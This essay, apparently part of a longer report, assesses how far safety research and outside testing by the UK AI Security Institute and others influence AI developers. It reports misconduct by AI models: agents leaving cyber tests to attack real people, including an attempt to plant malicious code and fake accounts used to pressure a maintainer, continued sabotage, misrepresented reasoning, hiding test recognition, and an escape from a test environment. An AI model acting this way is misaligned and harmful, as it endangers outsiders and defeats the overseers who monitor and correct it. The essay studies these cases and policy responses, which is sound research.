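*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far conversations with the models shifted people's opinions and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The study found that training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than tailoring its arguments to each person or making the model bigger, which were the methods many people had feared. This training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so if an ordinary conversation moved someone by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a conversation with a model trained to persuade would move them by up to about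 15. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The study's main strength is its size, and its main limit is that opinions can shift in a survey without changing how people vote. AISI's other research on politics was less alarming. In one experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot instructed to persuade differs from one used to look things up.

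Other researchers have built on the persuasion study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models from four companies using the study's "information prompt", which tells a chatbot to persuade with facts. In the experiments for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions, which is closer to the behaviour that matters in politics. But neither follow-up is evidence that a developer changed a model because of what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

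This study probably has the lowest counterfactual value of the five outputs. Five of its ten authors came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no affiliation with AISI. They could probably have run a smaller version without a government institute.

### Software that other testers build on

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a program that evaluators use to set tasks for a model, give it tools, score the results and log every step. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself. Related tools provide "sandboxes", closed environments where a model can run code without damaging anything outside. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that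 several other national institutes also use Inspect.

For software, validity mostly means that a test gives the same result whoever runs it. Inspect's shared format and detailed logs help with this, but Inspect can't fix a badly designed test. If most evaluators use it, its bugs may also affect them all.

The best evidence of Inspect's value is that organisations gave up their own software to use it. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company switched after a three-month trial. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own system, and it expected the move to take weeks of work and leave it with less control over design. But it also expected to stop duplicating other people's work and to share tests more easily. Apollo was also impressed with AISI's developers, who often answered complicated questions within hours and sometimes added a feature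 by the next morning.

AISI later wrote that Apollo had cited features, including secure sandboxes, that would have taken Apollo months to build. But Apollo's original statement was about features it expected Inspect to add, so it reflects Apollo's confidence in the team more than what the software could do at the time.

Apollo would have gone on testing models without Inspect, so what the toolkit adds is saved time and results that are easier to compare. METR, which built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, calls it "absolutely central" to its evaluations. New testers may gain more, since they would otherwise have to build everything themselves. Still, Inspect mainly lowers evaluators' costs, and developers must still spend money to fix the problems that testing reveals.

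### Tests whose makers don't know who uses them

Inspect's makers can see who has adopted it, but many researchers who build safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method) can't see who uses their work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these researchers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, for about an hour each, between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

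The interviewees hoped that developers would use safety benchmarks to improve their models step by step, track progress and compare products. One thought benchmarks could help outsiders hold developers to account, and perhaps help governments put regulations into practice. But the interviewees were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had published a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, and still "didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

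The industry interviewees didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal methods such as attacking their own systems, reading user logs and collecting complaints. One interviewee suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations. Another worried that a good score could give developers a false sense of safety.

The lack of feedback also makes the benchmarks worse. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of new models, which then score well without being any safer. One interviewee therefore gives each of his datasets an expiry date. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to. One had originally intended to, but lost the incentive when he couldn't tell whether anybody had adopted his work.

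The study's five participants came mostly from the researchers' own networks and can't represent the field. None of them described testing for hacking or biological weapons, where AISI works directly with developers and government agencies. The study is good evidence that a benchmark can be published, presented and then forgotten, but it can't show how often that happens.

Larger institutions also find it easier to count their outputs than to measure their effects. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's then director, lists ten of the institute's achievements. One concerns flaws that AISI helped to find and developers then fixed. Most of the others are reports, tests, tools, grants and partnerships. These may all be worthwhile, but their effect on any model is harder to trace.

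### An hour of capital spending

The Associated Press's figures for CAISI imply that AISI has a budget of about $80 million a year, which supports more than 100 technical staff. Philanthropic funding is on a similar scale. In 2025, Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single five-month call for proposals, which was only part of its safety portfolio.

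Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or roughly $2 billion a day, so the four companies would spend the equivalent of AISI's annual budget in about an hour.

This striking comparison is easy to overinterpret. Capital spending pays for data centres and chips that mostly serve customers, and Amazon's also pays for warehouses, so little of it is directed against safety. It would be fairer to compare against what the same companies spend on their own safety research, but they don't publish the figures needed.

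The cost of research also doesn't scale with the size of its subject. At the median price, the model usage for twelve Zero Energy runs would cost about $2,000. The larger expense was the months skilled people spent building the range, and money alone could not have bought access to an unreleased model.

The ratio does matter for things that testers and developers both need, such as staff and computing power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting excellent staff despite paying less than private companies, but it can't outbid those companies for everyone it wants. AISI's Trends Report says that AISI doesn't give models as much computing time as they could use, and often can't adapt them with extra training. A determined attacker might do both, so AISI may underestimate what the models can do.

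More money could reduce these problems by paying for several ranges at once, so that one is still hard when the next model arrives. But it would not give AISI any more legal power over a release than it has now.

### When safety research makes better products

Safety research could do harm, a worse outcome than going unused, by making AI more capable and speeding up the race. This would happen because the safety technique itself improves the product, whereas in risk compensation a safeguard leads developers to take more risk.

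The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's outputs and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their interest was in safety. People can recognise good behaviour, such as a good backflip, without being able to write a formula for it, and an AI that follows a bad formula may do something its designers never wanted.

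The method turned out to be commercially valuable. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The release greatly intensified competition between AI companies.

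Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was a fairly obvious next step that others would soon have taken, and that simpler methods, such as training a model on good examples, worked nearly as well. He accepted that it had sped up AI but thought the effect was small. He also thought that more advanced safety methods needed to build on it.

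The argument that others would soon have invented RLHF is plausible, but if it is right, safety researchers deserve little credit for making chatbots more polite and less likely to help criminals, as well as little blame for the commercial boom. The argument that later safety work depended on RLHF is better in this respect, because it gives a reason for safety researchers to have developed RLHF themselves.

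In terms of the race model, RLHF was a safety measure that helped developers compete. It improved the product as well as its behavior, so every major developer adopted it without any institution having to require it. The safety research that spreads fastest may therefore also be the most likely to speed up the race.

Some of AISI's and METR's work carries a milder version of this risk. Developers can use Inspect to test coding and reasoning as easily as dangers, and METR's time horizon gives them a number to compete over. Hackenburg and colleagues showed which kinds of training make a chatbot more persuasive, and AISI's Trends Report adds that such training can make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one.

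Christiano answered this concern in *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023), arguing that public knowledge of what AI can do reduces risk overall, even if it attracts some investment. I find this convincing for most of the testing discussed here, because developers already know a good deal about their own models, so governments and the public learn more from the results than developers do. I find it less convincing for instructions that others could follow, which is why AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests.

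### When a safety score measures general ability

A subtler problem is that a safety score may rise without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for about half of the safety benchmarks.

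Suppose three generations of a model score 40, 60 and 80 for general capability and 50, 65 and 80 on a test of truthfulness. The developer could advertise a safety improvement of 30 points. But if the newer models just know more facts, the developer would have gained those points without any safety research. Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve by itself.

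One defence of such benchmarks is that some kinds of safety depend on ability. A model that doesn't know two medicines are dangerous together can't warn a patient about them, and the warning helps the patient whether it came from safety research or from general progress. The correlation between safety scores and ability in past models may also break down in later ones, and researchers would notice only if they kept running the tests. These are good reasons to keep measuring, but they don't answer the complaint about priorities, because a problem that goes away as models improve needs less of a safety researcher's time.

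Later critics of safety benchmarks have identified faults that a benchmark could have even if it were completely independent of general capability. In a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, cited by Li and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that the benchmarks concentrate on known risks and often reduce complicated situations to a pass or a fail.

The safetywashing argument hardly applies to Zero Energy or METR's time horizons, because both are meant to measure capability and nobody presents a high score on either as good news about safety. It applies more to results such as the accuracy of chatbots in the persuasion research. Among the open models that AISI had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones made more accurate claims, which is the pattern Ren and colleagues warned about. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, accuracy varied widely even at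 large sizes, so something other than size made the difference there, and a developer could presumably change it.

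## Testing models before release without the power to stop it

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release requires the developer's permission, which AISI has no legal power to compel. According to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, Britain's former science department, AISI had nevertheless secured access agreements with the major developers. How much its tests can change depends largely on terms that the developers accept or refuse.

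### From the agreement to the public result

AISI makes a separate agreement with each company. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added one with Microsoft in May 2026, covering high-risk capabilities and safeguards. AISI tests only some systems, and in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time.

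The developer then supplies a version of the model, often an unfinished one. For example, Anthropic gave AISI access to an early snapshot (a copy of a model saved during development) on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a scheme that grades AI companies on safety. The date suggests that the snapshot was of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. If so, AISI had about a week before the launch.

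AISI used the time to look for misalignment, such as a model acting to preserve itself, and for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. It checked its results by varying key features of the test scenarios, which helps to show what caused a behaviour. Outside testers used Anthropic's models through an API, which let them send requests and receive answers without holding a copy of the model. Anthropic's settings prevented the company from storing these requests and answers, which kept the testers' questions out of its training data.

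Outside testers commonly have limited time and access, and little technical information about the system. They may miss a danger that appears only after weeks of testing, or overrate one because they can't see the other safeguards around the model.

AISI then privately tells developers about worrying capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggests ways to reduce particular risks. In the 2025 case, the outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own investigations of both the snapshots and the final versions. AISI had examined an early snapshot, which can behave differently from the model that people eventually use, so the public depended partly on Anthropic to check whether the findings still held for the final version.

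The developer then decides what to do. It can fix the flaw, add a safeguard around the model, limit who may use it, or launch anyway.

At first, AISI published very little of this. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, explained that AISI would not disclose detailed results or methods because people could use them to manipulate the tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations, alongside results for 22 unnamed models. AISI has since become more open, and in 2026 it published separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

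Publication can also come too late to affect the launch. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. A year later, AISI published results that included tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 only two days after that model came out. Those results could help customers decide whether to keep using the model, but they came too late for outsiders to cite in arguing for a delay.

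### What developers have fixed

The broadest evidence of uptake is that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the science department's annual report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the institute was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

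Finding dozens of vulnerabilities is a respectable result for a body that can only make requests of developers. But those vulnerabilities could range from a trick that works once in a thousand attempts to a method that unlocks every dangerous answer. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the developers would have found without help, and after a flaw is found, the developer still has to fix it.

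Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 on voluntary work with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI had seen the product before launch, but it attacked the released version and found two flaws that an attacker could have combined to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI repaired them within one business day, but the product was already in use.

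Anthropic's account comes closer to the ideal. Government testers tested several versions of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response, which should also stop related attacks that nobody had tried yet.

Both accounts are good evidence that developers act on outside findings, but they come from the companies, which chose what to report. They also concern flaws that the companies had strong reason to fix, since no developer wants criminals to hijack its customers' accounts. In the race model, such repairs slow a developer so little that it can make them without falling behind.

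Other findings have no quick fix. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage in its tests about twice as often as the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to produce work that misrepresented its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave in these ways, so the problem was not an inevitable result of progress. But removing such a tendency might require retraining the model, which takes far longer than a day.

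The clearest sign that a voluntary test had affected the race would be a developer postponing or cancelling a launch because of it. Delays are hard to see from outside because companies seldom announce launch dates long in advance. If a company put off a release by eight days to install a filter, as Larch did in the earlier example, outsiders would probably think it had launched on time. A count of repaired flaws doesn't reveal delays either, because a developer may repair a flaw and still launch on schedule. To show that a test delayed a launch, testers or developers would have to publish the planned date, the finding and the actual date.

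### How AISI lost access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos 5.1, made it available only to a set of American organisations, and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

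*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed it. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The policy applied "because they're American companies". Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the September releases as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

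On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration seemed to be softening its opposition to safety requirements more generally.

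Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without full access for longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story.

People usually describe AISI's access as depending on the companies' goodwill, but this episode shows that it also depends on the US government's. Neither company needed to be unhappy with AISI's work for the arrangement to break down. The British government has budgeted £240 million for the institute over four years, which lets it plan its staff and laboratories but cannot guarantee it access to the newest models.

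The White House, like AISI, only made a request, but companies have more reason to agree to a request from a government that can punish them. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic knew what might follow if it refused. A company that turns AISI down risks little more than bad publicity.

Access was also restored fairly quickly and without a new law. This is some comfort for people who favour voluntary testing, because somebody valued the relationship enough to restore it. The British government did not treat the matter as settled, though. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that it was preparing to push for tougher security measures and call for international regulation.

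### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in its own cyber tests had acted against people unconnected to the tests. It published a report on 4 August.

The agents were working on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did at the time, and that the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents misbehaved too, and Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, puts the total across both companies' agents at 19.

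In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people maintain and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but still called the incident serious.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how AISI designs the tests and their surroundings. The National Cyber Security Centre helped. AISI resumed most of its testing that week, about two months after its first report.

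The pause overlapped with the dispute over access. When Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September, AISI had still not resumed its riskiest cyber tests, and the White House reportedly did not want it to have the new models. If the models had needed to pass government testing before release, the companies would have had to wait or the government would have had to find another tester.

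This counts against voluntary testing, because the check disappeared just when the companies had new products to sell. But a release gate that depended on one institute would also cause problems, because every developer would have to wait while that institute fixed its mistakes. Companies could reasonably complain if a tester's own security failure kept them out of the market for two months. A government that wanted a gate would need several qualified testers, or a deadline after which a release could proceed.

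The incident also gives developers a defensible reason to be careful about which outside testers they give access to. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues for common rules on secure access, partly to prevent outsiders from stealing or manipulating models. A tester that wants a model with its safeguards off has to show that it can contain what the model does. AISI probably helped its case for access by publishing its failure, pausing and explaining the repairs.

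### Models that suspect a test

The other weakness of pre-release testing is harder to fix. A capable model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published the results on 2 December. The figure does not mean that the model always concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved better as a result. The model might also consider this when working for a customer, in which case its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour with customers.

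Suppose, as an invented example, that a model acts harmfully in 2% of the runs it does not identify as possible tests, and never in the others. If it identifies none of its runs in real use as possible tests, 100 of those runs have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful act. If it identifies 96% of the tester's runs as possible tests, only 0.08% of the tester's runs will include harmful behaviour, and 100 runs will have an 8% chance of revealing the problem. This is the worst case, since few models would behave so differently in the two situations, but a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot easily rule it out.

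Models under test have plenty of clues about their situation. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had already taken steps to hide this information.

Models' ability to recognise tests has already made some tests close to useless as evidence about the models' intentions. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Testers have little time for such experiments when a launch date is approaching. The post also describes research into the internal workings of a Mythos model,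 which found that the model could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning, so testers who read only that reasoning would underestimate the problem.

Apollo Research (2026) connects test recognition with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which developers are asked to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly. Testers might be more likely to notice a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested if they could examine its internal workings, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides whether to allow this.

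A model that suspects it is being tested may choose to behave well, so test recognition damages tests of what a model would choose to do much more than tests of what it can do. Tests of ability go wrong mainly if the model hides what it can do. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, even if it believed the network was part of a test.

Bad behaviour remains informative in both kinds of test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

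Mythos 5's victims in July were real, so it would be a mistake to excuse a model's harmful act because the model believed that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Pre-release tests are therefore better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe. This is awkward for an institution that can only advise, because a developer may be free to ignore a warning and happy to advertise a reassuring result that deserves less confidence.

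AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws a related lesson from the institute's pre-release tests. Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they need to be able to watch what their agents do and investigate afterwards. Several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Testing before release can't replace this continuing supervision, which developers control almost entirely.

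### Cooperation or compulsion

AISI has not used any of this to ask for more power. Its post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute wants to help the industry develop best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. The post follows Burnham's promise at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

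The same post warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development, which is a reason to go beyond pre-release testing, whoever does it. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the American foreign-policy think tank CEPA, describes how OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. A rule that applied only at launch would have come too late to prevent that attack.

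The best argument for cooperation is that developers share more with testers they trust. OpenAI supplied AISI with models whose hacking safeguards were turned off for the Zero Energy tests. AI companies have also let AISI attack the internal monitors they use to watch their own systems. A law could compel a company to supply a model, but it would be much harder to compel its engineers to say which part of the safeguards worries them most. They may also be less candid if the answer could lead to a fine.

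Companies have also kept cooperating with AISI after some unfavourable findings. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra. After the report on Mythos 5, Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour and published its results alongside AISI's, and AISI later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. A finding that a company should not release its most valuable model at all would test its goodwill harder, because losing a launch does more damage than an embarrassing report.

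Supporters of the voluntary approach can also point out that the science of testing is unsettled. A law that named a particular test, such as Zero Energy, could soon be out of date. This is a good argument against writing tests into law, but a weaker one against a legal right of access, since a law could require developers to supply their models and let the institute choose the tests.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, took the opposing view in 2024, arguing that voluntary testing without powers is too weak and that AISI's work needed to be part of a system of regulation. Events in 2026 support much of this argument. AISI lost access though it had done nothing to cause this, and launches continued without its tests.

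Voluntary testing is also likely to miss the models that need it most, because a developer that invites a tester in is probably more careful than one that refuses. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, as it has done with DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but only after the developer has published them. By then, users may already have copies that nobody can recall.

On balance, trust explains why AISI learns so much from the companies that cooperate, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is stronger on what happens when a company refuses or dislikes a result. The two approaches are partly compatible, because a government could keep AISI as a confidential adviser and give a separate regulator the power to demand access or act on a serious finding. Engineers might still withhold information if they thought AISI would pass it on, so the government would need clear rules about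 which findings the regulator could see.

British powers would also have limits. The leading developers are American, and a company that received conflicting instructions from London and Washington would probably follow Washington's. It could then release its model everywhere except Britain. The US government is better placed to set conditions, but its framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary too, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Differing national rules would also burden even willing companies. CEPA warns that they could face overlapping tests to different standards, although it quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in support of outside testing.

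Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a way for AISI to have more influence while relying less on early access. AISI could help set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify private firms that meet them. If government buyers then insisted on a certified test, AISI still could not block a release, but a developer that refused the test would lose government contracts.

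## Safety research and safety promises inside AI companies

Unlike outside testers, a developer's own safety staff can study a model as a normal part of its development and take concerns straight to the person who decides on the launch. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received such a warning in February 2025, days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior members of the safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Few outsiders could have reached Amodei so directly, but the warning came very late, while Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with its competitors.

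Safety frameworks are meant to make such decisions less hurried. In these published policies, a company states which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability.

### From a measurement to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four dangers:

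- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones
- sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily
- automating research, especially AI research

If Anthropic's testers find that a new model could significantly help a science graduate make a known weapon, the company's policy calls for filters on the model's answers, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Internal experts describe the remaining danger in a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is good enough and whether to go ahead with the model.

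Safety research can make that decision easier as well as stricter. Anthropic aimed to find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A company that finds holes faster can fix more of them before a launch date, so safety requires less delay.

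The thresholds leave a lot to judgement, however. One test for automated AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. If effective computing power, which combines more chips with better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, the pace has doubled when it grows about 81-fold, or two years' growth in one. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend would probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. AI could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold.

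In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a similar weakness. It uses eight claims, mostly about what is likely or unlikely, to argue that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe through bad aims of their own. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

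The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and models rated "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking, so even the top rating requires safeguards rather than prohibiting release.

### Who can overrule whom

The three companies' frameworks assign the final decision to different people. The table is based on Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the frameworks OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

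| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only in some cases |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Safety teams | Internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | The framework sets out no separate appeal |

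Safety researchers at all three companies advise but have no veto. At OpenAI, the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the board can reverse that decision. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on conditions that included giving the Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release. The committee can therefore constrain OpenAI, but only if it learns of a problem in time and is willing to act.

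The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the company's directors. The board and the trust usually hear about a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. But the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure would find this argument the most tempting.

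Companies can also change their own safety standards. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models against theft, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing one would hardly affect that danger. That may be right, but a standard does little to constrain a company that can revise it the week before having to meet it.

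### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety promise than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explaining that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

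Anthropic gives the same reason at more length in its current policy. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

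OpenAI and Google had already made their promises conditional. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's more loosely worded February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

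If Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier, has safeguards rated 8 on a ten-point scale and Alder releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3, a rule like OpenAI's could let Larch lower its safeguards to 4. The rule prevents Larch from matching Alder, but it still lets other companies lower their safeguards most of the way to the level of the least careful one.

Anthropic's policy also has clauses that can raise standards. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a promise to burn its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to delay until it at least matches them. And if one competitor finds a better safeguard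 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay.

These conditions are hard to meet. One careless rival could be enough to loosen OpenAI's requirements, while Anthropic's promise to match the others applies only if all of them are careful. If each of five competitors is independently 90% likely to be careful enough, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. Both of Anthropic's promises to delay also cover only models that can automate AI research, not those that are dangerous only because they can help make weapons.

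Another problem with arguments from marginal risk is that every company can make them at once. If five developers each create an independent 2% risk of disaster, the total risk is 9.6%. If one of them stopped, the total would fall only to 7.8%, so each can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it. Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

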